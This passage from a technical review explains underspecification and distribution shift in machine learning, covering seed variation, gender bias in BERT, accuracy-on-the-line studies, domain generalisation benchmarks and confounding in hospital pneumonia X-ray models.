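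Two of the copies also had nearly identical calibration on the four familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the fifth. If a clinic with that camera referred everyone above a fixed level of predicted risk, the number of patients it referred could depend on the seed.

The evidence from skin images is much weaker. The team trained ten copies of a model that identifies skin conditions and compared their accuracy across skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which classifies skin by its response to sunlight. Accuracy on types II and IV varied more between copies than overall accuracy did. The team then randomly shuffled the skin-type labels to see how much accuracy would vary by chance in groups of the same size.

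| Skin type | Images | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| II | 437 | 0.29 |
| III | 2,619 | 0.54 |
| IV | 798 | 0.03 |
| V | 109 | 0.42 |

Only skin type IV stands out, but across four independent groups, chance alone would produce at least one p-value of 0.03 or lower about 11% of the time. D'Amour and colleagues call this analysis exploratory. It is a reason to check each trained copy on each skin type separately, but it doesn't establish that the seed changes how fairly the model treats different skin types.

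### Stereotypes and shortcuts in text

BERT, a Google language model, first learns to fill in missing words in a large body of text (pretraining) and then adapts to a particular task (fine-tuning). D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT five times with different seeds and fine-tuned each version 20 times per task, giving 100 models for each task.

In one task, the model rated how similar two sentences are. On held-out data, the correlation between its ratings and people's ranged from 0.87 to 0.90. In the stress test, the model compared "a doctor is walking" with "a woman is walking" and with "a man is walking", and did the same for other professions. The difference between the two ratings measures how strongly the model links a profession to women.

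The team then correlated these differences with the share of women in each profession in the United States. A model that ignored gender would have a correlation near zero. Across the 100 models, the correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

In another task, the model decides which person a pronoun refers to. Across seeds, held-out accuracy stayed between 96.0% and 96.5%, but the correlation with employment statistics ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier researchers had found a range of 0.31 to 0.55 across different types of model, so changing the seed affected the correlation about as much as changing the type of model.

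Accuracy and reliance on gender were only weakly related, with rank correlations of 0.21 for sentence similarity and 0.08 for pronouns. The models therefore didn't need strong gender associations to be accurate, which rules out structural conflict as the main explanation.

Both the pretraining seed and the fine-tuning seed mattered. Models that shared a pretraining run tended to have similar gender correlations, especially on the pronoun task. A developer who downloads a pretrained model therefore inherits some of these correlations from someone else's single training run.

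The team also tested the five pretrained versions directly on StereoSet, a benchmark that combines a score for choosing sensible words with a score for avoiding stereotyped ones. Their overall scores spanned 3.35 points, more than the gap between the top six models on the public leaderboard, even though those six differed in size, architecture and training data. A difference in score among those six could therefore come from the random seed rather than the architecture.

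The models' reliance on reasoning shortcuts varied in the same way. The team fine-tuned the models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and held-out accuracy stayed between 83.4% and 84.4%. Accuracy varied much more on stress tests that penalise shortcuts, such as assuming that two sentences agree because they share many words. For most of these tests, the rank correlation between stress-test accuracy and held-out accuracy was close to zero, though it reached about 0.4 for sentences with spelling mistakes. Results on different stress tests were also only weakly related, so a copy that passes one may still fail another.

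### Kidney injury and the hospital timetable

Another model predicts whether a hospital patient will develop acute kidney injury within 48 hours. Doctors diagnose the condition from the level of creatinine in the blood. Most patients have it measured in a routine morning test, but patients whose doctors are worried about them may have extra tests later in the day. In the records that D'Amour and colleagues used, 5% to 6% of creatinine tests before noon were associated with kidney injury, compared with about 9% of later ones. Yet the rate of kidney injury among all patients hardly changed with the time of day.

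A model can therefore use the time of a test as a clue to what the doctors suspect. That clue could fail in a hospital with a different timetable. To measure how much the models relied on it, the team changed the times of day in patients' records. In a second version of this test, they also removed blood results that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis.

They tested 15 models, using five seeds for each of three types of recurrent unit, the component that carries information from one time step to the next. They scored each model by the normalised area under the precision-recall curve, which reflects both the share of cases a model catches and the share of its alarms that are correct. Within each six-hour period of the day, the gap between the best and worst models was about 1.2 points on the original data. It grew to between 1.6 and 2.0 points after both changes.

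Most of that gap came from the type of unit. After both changes, the five models of any one type differed by at most 0.7 points in overall score, so the average scores are weak evidence that the seed matters.

Individual decisions provide stronger evidence. The team took tests from between midnight and 6 a.m., moved them to the afternoon and removed extra blood results, then compared how two models that differed only in their seeds responded. One model withdrew 1,400 warnings and the other 1,206, but only 423 of these were for the same patient at the same time. The models also issued 394 and 764 new warnings, with 103 in common. Warnings changed for only about half a percent of the early-morning tests, but the seed largely determined which patients were affected.

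The team then retrained a model without the time of day. Its score on held-out data was 36.8, slightly above the range of 34.6 to 36.6 for the original 15, so a developer could drop the column without lowering the held-out score. But the team could still recover the time of day from the model's internal state with 85% accuracy, presumably because other columns, such as the number of tests, also vary over the day.

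### A thousand genetic scores

The genetic experiment used simple linear models and varied the choice of inputs instead of the seed. A *polygenic score* adds up the small effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait, here the pressure inside the eye. People tend to inherit neighbouring variants together, so researchers often cannot tell from one population's data which variant in a group affects the trait. They usually keep one variant from each group.

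D'Amour and colleagues found 4,054 genetic variants linked to eye pressure and sorted them into 129 groups. They built 1,000 scores, each using one variant from every group. One score used the variants that a standard program selects, and the other 999 used variants chosen at random. They trained the scores on 82,309 people from the UK Biobank whom they classed as British by genetic similarity, then tested them on another 9,662 people classed as British and 14,898 who were not.

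All 1,000 scores performed about equally well on the British test set, but their errors varied far more in the other group. The rank correlation between the scores' results in the two groups was 0.135, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.07 to 0.20. The program's standard choice was slightly better than the random ones on British data, but no better in the other group.

The likely reason is that the variants people inherit together differ between populations. A variant that is merely inherited along with the important one can therefore be a good substitute for it in one population and a poor one in another. The ambiguity is the same as with the lesion and the scanner tag, except that here the substitutes are only nearly interchangeable.

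### What the design can miss

Retraining isolates the effect of arbitrary choices well. Every copy learns from the same examples, so differences in the data cannot explain why one copy handles a stress test better than another. But fifty seeds explore only a small part of the near-optimal set. D'Amour and colleagues say that their method underestimates underspecification because developers also make many other choices that leave held-out scores unchanged, such as the training algorithm, the size of its steps and the number of examples it processes at once.

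A lack of variation between seeds is therefore hard to interpret. In the hospital example with a perfect tie, the printed tag might be so much easier to learn than the lesion that all fifty seeds produced the tag rule. Every copy would then fail the same way at the second hospital, which would look like a structural conflict even though the lesion rule has the same held-out score. To distinguish the two cases, the hospital would have to train a model without the tag and see whether its held-out score fell, as the kidney researchers did with the time of day.

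A stress test also differs from a deployment. Few users will submit photographs with the most severe pixelation, and no hospital shifts its patients' records forward by twelve hours. The Department of Veterans Affairs had also altered the kidney data to protect privacy, so they were suitable only for research on methods. These experiments establish that a held-out score leaves important behaviour undetermined, but a clinic cannot use them to work out how many patients a particular copy would harm.

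### Newer language models

Researchers have since repeated this experiment with newer language models, mostly small ones, because pretraining a large commercial model dozens of times would be extremely expensive.

The clearest differences come from an artificial task. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small models to classify strings of parentheses. Every string labelled "true" had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and was properly nested, like "(())". Every "false" string failed both conditions, so a model could succeed by counting or by checking the nesting. The string ")(" separates the two rules because its counts are equal but its nesting is wrong.

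All 270 models reached at least 99% held-out accuracy. On strings where the rules give different answers, one large cluster of models counted symbols and another checked the nesting. A small third cluster used only the first symbol, a rule that would have misclassified half of the false examples in training. The models in this third cluster evidently used a better rule on strings like those in training and the first-symbol rule elsewhere.

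The seed influenced which rule a model followed, but the number of layers and the strength of weight decay (a penalty on large weights) mattered more. One-layer models never learned nesting, whatever the seed. This supports the view that changing the seed alone reveals only part of a pipeline's underspecification.

Models trained on ordinary text look more consistent. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 pretraining runs, with ten seeds for each of five model sizes between 14 million and 410 million parameters. Models of the same size generally reached similar accuracy on standard benchmarks and went through the same phases of learning at the same points in training. The only two outliers were runs at the largest size, and both had sudden jumps in error during training.

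However, models with similar accuracy often gave different answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two models agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was about 0.5 by the end of training. On questions with four equally popular options, two models with that kappa would give the same answer about 62% of the time.

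These results are compatible with those from the parentheses task. Li and colleagues built training data that different rules fit equally well, then tested the models on inputs where those rules gave different answers. The benchmarks in *PolyPythias* measure average ability and were not designed to distinguish between such rules.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, used the same family of models to study when copies grow alike. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, meaning a word or part of a word. They compared the probabilities p and q from two copies using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the copies agree exactly:

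KL(p, q) = Σ p(s) × log( p(s) / q(s) )

The sum runs over all possible next tokens s. For about the first 16 training steps, every copy gave nearly equal probability to every token. By step 256 the copies were much more alike, because they had all learned how common each word is. They then became less alike until about step 2,000, as they began to use the surrounding text in different ways. After that, copies of the larger models slowly became more alike again, while copies of the smallest hardly did.

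The models' error on ordinary text fell throughout training, so for a time the copies became less similar even as they became more accurate. By the end, the copies agreed most on common words and on grammatical words such as "the". They agreed less on nouns, verbs and adjectives, and on rare tokens they differed more than they had before training.

If the trend with size continues, copies of today's much larger models would agree more closely than these did. This is speculative, since the largest model here had 410 million parameters.

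Two studies from 2026 also found mostly small effects. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) trained language models with three seeds and tested whether they preferred grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones under 3,264 combinations of conditions. The median gap between the best and worst seeds was 0.020 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about one percentage point of accuracy for a model well above chance. In a tenth of the combinations, the gap was at least 0.16, or about eight points.

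*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) fine-tuned a model with 14 billion parameters on mathematical reasoning, again with three seeds. At the end of training, the standard deviation of the copies' scores ranged from 0.2 to 1.6 points across eight benchmarks, including several unrelated to mathematics. All three copies started from the same pretrained model, so the experiment could not detect differences that arise in pretraining.

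Three seeds are also too few to rule out occasional bad runs. In *PolyPythias*, two of the ten runs at the largest size were outliers. At that rate, a researcher who trained three copies would see no outlier about half the time.

Average scores can also hide large disagreements between fine-tuned models. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT, with five seeds on 13 tasks. Two copies agreed on 98% of cases when judging whether a film review was positive. On COPA, which asks the model to choose between two possible causes or effects of an event, average accuracy was 73% and two copies agreed on only 68% of cases. Two models with that accuracy would agree on 61% if their mistakes were independent. These were held-out examples, so the disagreement is predictive multiplicity, not a failure under distribution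 shift.

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) compared 150 models and found that the requests a model refuses after safety training depend more on its particular pretraining run than on its pretraining data.

### Requirements left out of prompts

Many developers now build applications by writing instructions, called a *prompt*, for an existing language model instead of training their own. A prompt can be underspecified too. For example, a company might ask a model to act as a friendly travel adviser but forget to tell it to mention visa requirements. Some models will mention them anyway and others won't, though all of them will have followed the prompt.

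In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. They wrote prompts that stated only some of the requirements, then checked the models' answers against all of them.

In 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. That share was 70.7% for requirements about format, such as starting with a summary, and 22.9% for requirements that apply only in certain circumstances, such as warning about bad weather. A developer who reads a few sample answers could easily miss failures of the second kind, because the relevant circumstances may not arise.

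The unstated behaviour was also less stable. When a newer version of a model replaced an older one, 5.9% of unstated requirements were met more than 20% less often, almost twice the rate for stated requirements. One update to OpenAI's GPT-4o, between May and August 2024, made the model 48% less likely to produce text that readers could skim, even though the developer's prompt had not changed. With each new version, the model's supplier determines behaviour that the developers left unspecified, as the random seed can in a pipeline.

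Stating every requirement only partly solved the problem. The models met 98.7% of requirements when each prompt contained one. When a prompt contained 19, GPT-4o met 85.0% and Meta's smaller Llama 3.3 met 79.7%. Some requirements conflicted, but the models missed others for no obvious reason other than the length of the list. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may handle long lists better.

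Yang and colleagues therefore searched automatically for the best set of requirements to state in the prompt. With Llama 3.3, this improved average accuracy by 3.8% and shortened the prompts by 41% to 45%, mostly by dropping instructions that the model would have followed anyway. The developer still needs a test for every requirement, including those the prompt omits, and must rerun them all whenever the model changes.

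## Comparing thousands of models across a shift

Among retrained copies of one model, held-out scores barely predicted which copy would do best on a stress test. Comparisons of many different models seem to contradict this. When researchers plot each model's *in-distribution accuracy* (on held-out data from the training source) against its *out-of-distribution accuracy* (on data from a different source), the points often fall almost exactly on a line.

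### Accuracy on the line

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared more than 3,000 models, including neural networks of many designs and older methods such as random forests. The team also varied the training settings, the length of training and the amount of data, then tested each model on data from its training source and from at least one other source.

Models trained on ImageNet were also tested on ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photographs collected by nearly the same procedure. Across 219 models, a straight line accounted for 99.6% of the variation in accuracy on the new photographs (R² = 0.996).

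| Training data | New data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small photographs | CIFAR-10.2, a re-collection | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras | Other cameras, pretrained models | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras | Other cameras, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

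The models still lost accuracy on the new data, but by a predictable amount. Training a CIFAR-10 model for longer, or on more images from the same source, moved it along the line but not off it. Some models that had never trained on CIFAR-10 did fall off the line. For example, networks trained only on ImageNet lost less accuracy between the two CIFAR test sets than the line predicted.

The lines are this straight only on the *probit scale*, which converts an accuracy into a position on a bell curve:

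probit(accuracy) = the value z for which that share of a standard bell curve lies below z

An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1, 97.7% becomes 2 and 99.9% becomes 3. The scale stretches the region near 100%, where a gain of one percentage point removes a large share of the remaining errors. If models fell on a line with slope 0.7 passing through 50% on both axes, those with in-distribution accuracies of 80%, 90% and 99% would score about 72%, 82% and 95% on the new data.

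Miller and colleagues proved that such a line appears in a simple setting. The inputs for each of two labels follow a bell curve in d dimensions, with standard deviation σ. The shift multiplies the distance between the two averages by α and the standard deviation by γ, and also pushes the inputs by an amount β in a random direction. For any linear classifier chosen without knowledge of that direction, with probability at least 1 − δ:

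distance from a line of slope α/γ ≤ (β/γσ) × √(2 ln(2/δ)/d)

In high dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the direction a given classifier uses, so the push hardly affects it. With 100,000 dimensions, β = 0.5 and γ = σ = 1, the classifier has a 95% chance of falling within 0.0043 of the line, a difference of less than 0.2 percentage points in accuracy.

The linear relationship can fail if an adversary who has seen the models chooses the direction of the shift. D'Amour and colleagues' theorem about random feature models assumes such an adversary, so it doesn't contradict the linear relationship. The relationship can also fail if the shift changes the data's pattern of variation. When Miller and colleagues added noise of equal strength in every direction to CIFAR-10 images, the linear fit had an R² of only 0.44. R² rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same pattern of variation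 as the images.

### Range restriction

The seed experiments and the straight lines can both be right because a correlation depends on how much the models differ. Suppose that each extra point of in-distribution accuracy brings one extra point of out-of-distribution accuracy on average, and that models scatter around this trend with a standard deviation of 1 point. If the in-distribution accuracies have a standard deviation of s points, then:

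correlation = s / √(s² + 1)

The correlation is 0.995 when s is 10 but only 0.10 when s is 0.1, although the trend and the scatter are the same. Statisticians call this effect *range restriction*. Miller and colleagues compared models as different as random forests and modern neural networks, while the 50 copies of ResNet-50 had a standard deviation of only 0.11 points on ImageNet.

The largest scatter in that seed experiment, a standard deviation of 2.4 points in the copies' accuracy on pixelated images, could go unnoticed in a plot of many models. With that much scatter and a 10-point spread in held-out accuracy, the correlation would still be 0.97. A developer can therefore use held-out accuracy to reject a much weaker model, but not to choose between two good ones. The line also describes only accuracy, so it does not show how models behave in other ways, such as how strongly a language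 model links professions to gender.

### Tissue slides from a new hospital

Range restriction can't explain the results on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from breast cancer patients at five hospitals. The model predicts whether a small patch of tissue contains a tumour. Hospitals stain and scan their slides differently, and the test images come from a hospital that is absent from the training data.

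Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored from about 50%, the same as guessing, to 95% at the new hospital. The variation remained large after they averaged each model's results over ten training runs, so the random seed was not the only cause. Strong data augmentation, which trains a model on randomly altered copies of its images, reduced the variation but did not eliminate it.

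Part of the variation may come from the test set. Patches from the same slide look alike, so a test set contains fewer independent cases than patches. When Miller and colleagues created an artificial version of this problem by filling a test set with near-copies of a few images, out-of-distribution accuracy varied more.

Camelyon17 is one of ten datasets in *WILDS*, a benchmark that Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled to study realistic shifts. Their models averaged 93.2% on held-out patches from the training hospitals and 70.3% at the new one. This gap alone does not prove that the shift caused the loss, because the new hospital's slides could be harder to read. But some of Miller and colleagues' models scored 95% there, so the slides can't be much harder for every model.

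Koh and colleagues explain how to separate the effect of the shift from the difficulty of the new data. A detector trained on European wheat fields may do worse in North America because the plants grow closer together, which would make the task harder for any detector. They trained another detector on images from both regions and tested both detectors on the same North American fields. Accuracy was 63.3% with the mixed training data and 49.6% with European images alone, so the shift itself lowered accuracy by about 14 points.

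### When better scores go with worse results

On some data, the models that do best in-distribution do worst elsewhere. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) took ten Camelyon17 networks with different seeds and retrained only the last layer of each, for one to ten passes through the data. For nearly all of the ten networks, the versions with higher in-distribution accuracy had lower accuracy at the new hospital.

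In-distribution accuracy varied little between the models, so the team also trained sets of 24 last layers with a penalty for relying on the same features. The in-distribution accuracy of these models varied much more. As it increased, accuracy at the new hospital rose up to a point and then fell.

The falling trends would not have shown up in an ordinary comparison. When Teney and colleagues pooled the ten networks and kept only the versions with ten passes of training, the plot showed a vertical line instead. They also found inverse trends, of varying strength, on four of five other datasets. The table gives their interpretation of the patterns such plots can show.

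| Pattern across models | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Rising line | Mild shift |
| Vertical line | Underspecification |
| No clear trend | Underspecification, often on a harder task |
| Flat line at low accuracy | Shift too severe for any of the models |
| Falling line | Structural conflict |

Range restriction complicates these diagnoses. Researchers often keep only the models with the best in-distribution scores, and this thin vertical slice of the plot can hide the overall trend. Teney and colleagues criticise a benchmark study that reported no correlation when all its methods had in-distribution accuracies of 98% to 99%, a range too narrow to reveal a trade-off. They also say it is hard to estimate how common inverse trends are. Many of their own models came from a method designed to produce unusual solutions, so their experiments show that trade-offs exist in real data, but not that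 developers usually encounter them.

Wrong labels can also reverse the trend. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 models on satellite images after adding a spurious link between region and label. With clean labels, in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy rose together. When they corrupted each label with a probability of 0.5, models that fitted every training label showed the opposite trend. Models that had not memorised all the wrong labels, for example because training stopped early, showed a positive but weaker trend.

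To memorise a wrong label, a model has to use details of the image that are irrelevant to the task. A shift in those details can then change its answer. Sanyal and colleagues proved a lower bound on the resulting error for a linear classifier that uses n irrelevant features:

chance of error after the shift ≥ 1 − exp(−n(τγ − C/n)² / 2σ²M²)

The weights on these features have sizes between τ and M. The shift pushes the features against those weights by γ on average, and σ measures how much that push varies. C is the classifier's largest score on an input it assigns to the positive class, and the bound assumes that C is at most nτγ. With τ = M = σ = 1, γ = 0.5 and C = 10, the error rate is at least about 12% for n = 25 irrelevant features and above 99.9% for n = 100.

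More data from the same source would not necessarily help, because a larger dataset with the same rate of wrong labels contains more wrong labels to memorise. But corrupting labels with a probability of 0.5 is extreme, and many developers stop training before a model memorises everything.

### Benchmarks that leave the shortcut useful

A rising line could mean that models rarely use spurious features, or that using them still improves accuracy on the new data. In the hospital example, the lesion matched the diagnosis in 85% of images and the tag matched it in 95%. If the tag matched in 90% of images at the second hospital, the tag rule would still beat the lesion rule, and a plot of the two would show a rising line. The order would reverse only if the tag matched in less than 85% of images.

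Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that many standard benchmarks have this flaw. In a useful test, the spurious correlation must reverse or weaken enough in the new data, a condition given in their earlier paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*. They proved that accuracy on the line disappears when a shift exposes a model's reliance on spurious features. Most of the leading datasets they audited still show the line, so these are poor tests of whether a training method removes that reliance.

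The datasets are still useful. A shift that leaves the tag informative is still a real shift, and a hospital that faced only such shifts would do better with the tag rule. Selecting only benchmarks without a line would also make spurious features look more harmful than they typically are. A benchmark without a line isn't necessarily good either, since range restriction and wrong labels can also remove the line.

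### Searching for the images where better models do worse

Models with higher accuracy on the original distribution can also have higher accuracy on a shifted test set as a whole, yet lower accuracy on part of it. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces OODSelect, a method for finding such parts.

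The researcher first trains many models on the same source and measures their in-distribution accuracy. The researcher then makes a large table with a row for each model and a column for each out-of-distribution image, entering a 1 if the model classified the image correctly and a 0 if it did not. Finally, the researcher chooses a number S and looks for the S images on which accuracy has the lowest correlation with in-distribution accuracy.

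There are far too many combinations to try, so OODSelect gives each image a weight wⱼ between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights gradually to minimise:

correlation(in-distribution accuracy, weighted out-of-distribution accuracy) + λ(S − Σwⱼ)²

The second term, with strength λ, keeps the total weight close to S. Finally, the researcher checks the correlation on models that were not used in the selection.

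In one experiment, the team trained 1,800 models on four collections of chest X-rays to recognise whether an image showed any abnormality, then tested them on a fifth collection of 71,433 images. On all of these images, the correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy was 0.86. On a selected subset of 55,000 images, 77% of the total, it was −0.60.

Both can be true. Suppose, for illustration, that a model with better in-distribution accuracy does 1 point worse on the selected 77% of images but 20 points better on the rest. Its overall accuracy is then almost 4 points higher. A correlation measures how consistent a trend is, not how steep, so −0.60 does not mean that better models lost many points on the selected images.

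The largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower varied greatly in size between datasets. It covered about 40% of the images from one Camelyon17 hospital, about half of a set of online comments, and only 6% of a set of sketches used to test models trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons.

A search through so many combinations could have found a negative correlation by chance. Testing on separate models partly addresses this, because a pattern that depended on chance errors by the first models should have disappeared. The correlation stayed negative, though weaker, when the two groups of models had entirely different architectures. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation, and subsets of the images that models most often got wrong had correlations near zero.

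These checks show that the trend applies to new models, but all of those models were tested on the same selected images. To show that it applies to new patients, researchers would have to define the subset by a characteristic and test the trend on other X-rays with that characteristic. The selected images differed from the full collection in some recorded characteristics. For example, 68% had a label for less common conditions of the lung's lining, compared with 61% of the full collection, but that difference is too small to identify the subset.

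The cause is also uncertain. Mislabelled images could produce a falling trend without any spurious feature, because a better model is more likely to disagree with a wrong label. But wrong labels should also have hurt the better vision-language models, which had not been trained specifically on the four source collections. These models showed a correlation of 0.94 on selected chest X-rays, which counts against this explanation. Salaudeen and colleagues caution that the result doesn't show that such models are robust, since the X-rays from all the hospitals may be equally unfamiliar to them, or equally familiar if the training data included them.

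### Robust training against ordinary training

Researchers have proposed many training methods to prevent these failures, including invariant risk minimization (IRM). Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, 2020) introduced a testbed called DomainBed and used it to compare eight such methods with ordinary training, which minimises average error. They trained 45,900 networks on seven image datasets, giving every method the same network designs and the same number of tuning attempts.

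Ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy out of distribution, while the alternatives ranged from 65.5% to 67.2%. With a large network, data augmentation and careful tuning, ordinary training beat the best published results for specialised methods on four datasets. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) attributes most of the earlier reported gains to inconsistent evaluation.

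The results also depended on how the models' settings were chosen. These averages come from choosing the settings with the best accuracy on held-out data from the training sources. With this method, IRM scored 51.8% and ordinary training 52.0% on Coloured MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits whose colour is a spurious feature. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose the settings using data from the test source, IRM scored 70.2% and ordinary training 58.5%. IRM could produce a better model, but developers selecting by in-distribution accuracy would reject it, as they would reject the lesion rule in a structural conflict. Developers can't select models using data from the test source if they have no labelled data from the new environment.

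Koh and colleagues tested three specialised methods on the more realistic shifts in WILDS. CORAL trains a network so that its internal features have similar averages and patterns of variation in every source, while Group DRO concentrates training on the group with the highest error. The scores below are percentages, but the measure differs between rows, so they are comparable only within a row.

| Task and measure | In-distribution, ordinary | New data, ordinary | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
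|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours, average accuracy | 93.2 | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| Wildlife, F1 averaged over species | 47.0 | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Land use, worst region | 48.6 | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| Toxic comments, worst group | 92.2 | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |

For toxic comments, the in-distribution figure is the average over all comments. The differences on the tumour task are uncertain, because repeated runs of the same method had standard deviations of 6 to 8 points. The methods clearly helped only on the comments task, where the training data included and labelled every group in the test, so the methods could use the labels to protect specific groups. They helped much less with hospitals and cameras that were missing from the training data.

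Wang and colleagues found a similar result on tabular data when they compared 45 methods in 90,000 configurations. Some of these methods train for the worst case within a defined set of possible shifts. For those methods, the choice of underlying model and the tuning affected performance more than how the set was defined.

### When the same inputs mean something else

Most of these image benchmarks change how the inputs look but not what they mean. In tabular data, the relation between inputs and labels often changes too. Liu, Wang and colleagues built the WhyShift benchmark from census and traffic data for *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, an earlier version of Wang and colleagues' study. They examined 169 pairs of settings in which a model lost more than 8 points of accuracy. In 87.2% of the pairs, more than half the loss came from a change in P(Y | X), the probability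 of each label given the input. The paper's introduction instead attributes the loss mainly to such changes in 80% of the pairs.

To separate the causes, they compared the settings on inputs that occur in both. If p(x) and q(x) are how often an input x occurs in the training and new settings, its weight in the comparison is proportional to:

p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

The weight is large only when the input is common in both settings. If a model makes more errors on these shared inputs in the new setting, the relation between inputs and labels must have changed. The rest of the drop in performance comes from a different mix of inputs.

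| Task | Training data → new data | Points lost | Share from changed P(Y given X) | R² across models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic accidents | California → Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.038 |
| Income | California → Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.191 |
| Taxi data | New York → Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.511 |
| Public health coverage | 2010 → 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.749 |
| Income | Mostly younger → mostly older Californians | 11.2 | 0% | 0.841 |

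The line was clearest when a change in the mix of inputs caused most of the loss, but this pattern is loose. The taxi models had a much higher R² than the accident models, even though a changed relation between inputs and outcomes explained all of the taxi models' loss. Liu and colleagues chose these examples to cover a range of shifts, and they created the last one by resampling people of different ages. R² also depends on how widely the models' accuracies vary.

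Knowing where the relation changed can help developers decide what data to collect. The income models for California and Puerto Rico differed most for college-educated people in business and education jobs, so a team could start by collecting new labels for that group.

### From a benchmark to a deployment

A benchmark can show that a failure is possible and compare methods under equal conditions, but it can't measure how often shifts cause failures. Koh and colleagues selected datasets on which accuracy fell substantially and left out others with real shifts but no large loss, such as some with restaurant reviews and road scenes from different places. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz question whether some DomainBed tasks are realistic, noting that someone who wanted to classify cartoons would simply label a few cartoons.

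Accuracy on the line also helps a buyer less than its high R² suggests. To predict a model's accuracy at a particular hospital, the buyer needs that hospital's line, and fitting it requires testing several models on labelled data from there. The buyer could use the same data to test the model directly. A sample of 400 independent cases would estimate its accuracy to within about 5 percentage points, with roughly 95% confidence. That is enough to distinguish a Camelyon17 model that works at the new hospital from one that performs at chance, but not to choose between two models whose accuracies differ by one percentage point.

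## Audits that reveal what a model relies on

A drop in accuracy at a new hospital does not show which feature the model wrongly relied on. To find out, auditors choose test patients more carefully, alter the images, or train models whose workings people can read. Many of the best-documented cases come from medicine, and most of them involve confounding.

### How a hospital comes to predict pneumonia

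For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Most of Mount Sinai's images came from portable machines, which staff use for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. Mount Sinai's labelling software also counted an image as positive even if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

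The hospital is the confounder here. Its scanners, its image processing and the metal tokens that its technicians place in the frame to mark left and right all affect how an image looks. The hospital also affects how likely the image is to have a pneumonia label. The token therefore predicts pneumonia, although neither causes the other.

A network trained to identify the hospital was correct for more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai images. The token was a strong clue, but covering it would not have hidden the hospital. When the team divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

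The team then trained a network to detect pneumonia using images from both hospitals. Its AUC was 0.931 on held-out images from the two hospitals combined, but 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone, 0.733 on the NIH images alone and 0.815 on images from Indiana. Recognising the hospital can help to rank patients in the combined images, but not patients from the same hospital. A rule that ignored the X-ray and ranked patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate had an AUC of 0.861 on the combined images, because about nine in ten of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, compared with about one in five of the other images.

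To test whether the difference in disease rates was responsible, Zech and colleagues assembled five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Every group had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and the groups differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate, NIH | AUC, both hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
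| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The better the hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the model did on held-out images, but none of that gain carried over to Indiana. It is less certain whether unequal pneumonia rates made the models worse in Indiana, because the data from there contained only 39 pneumonia cases and each AUC in the last column could be off by about 0.09 in either direction.

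A team that chose its training data by held-out AUC would pick the most unequal group (0.899) over the balanced one (0.739).

Training at a single hospital does not remove the problem, because departments differ too. Another network distinguished portable X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the system stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

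### Matching patients who received similar care

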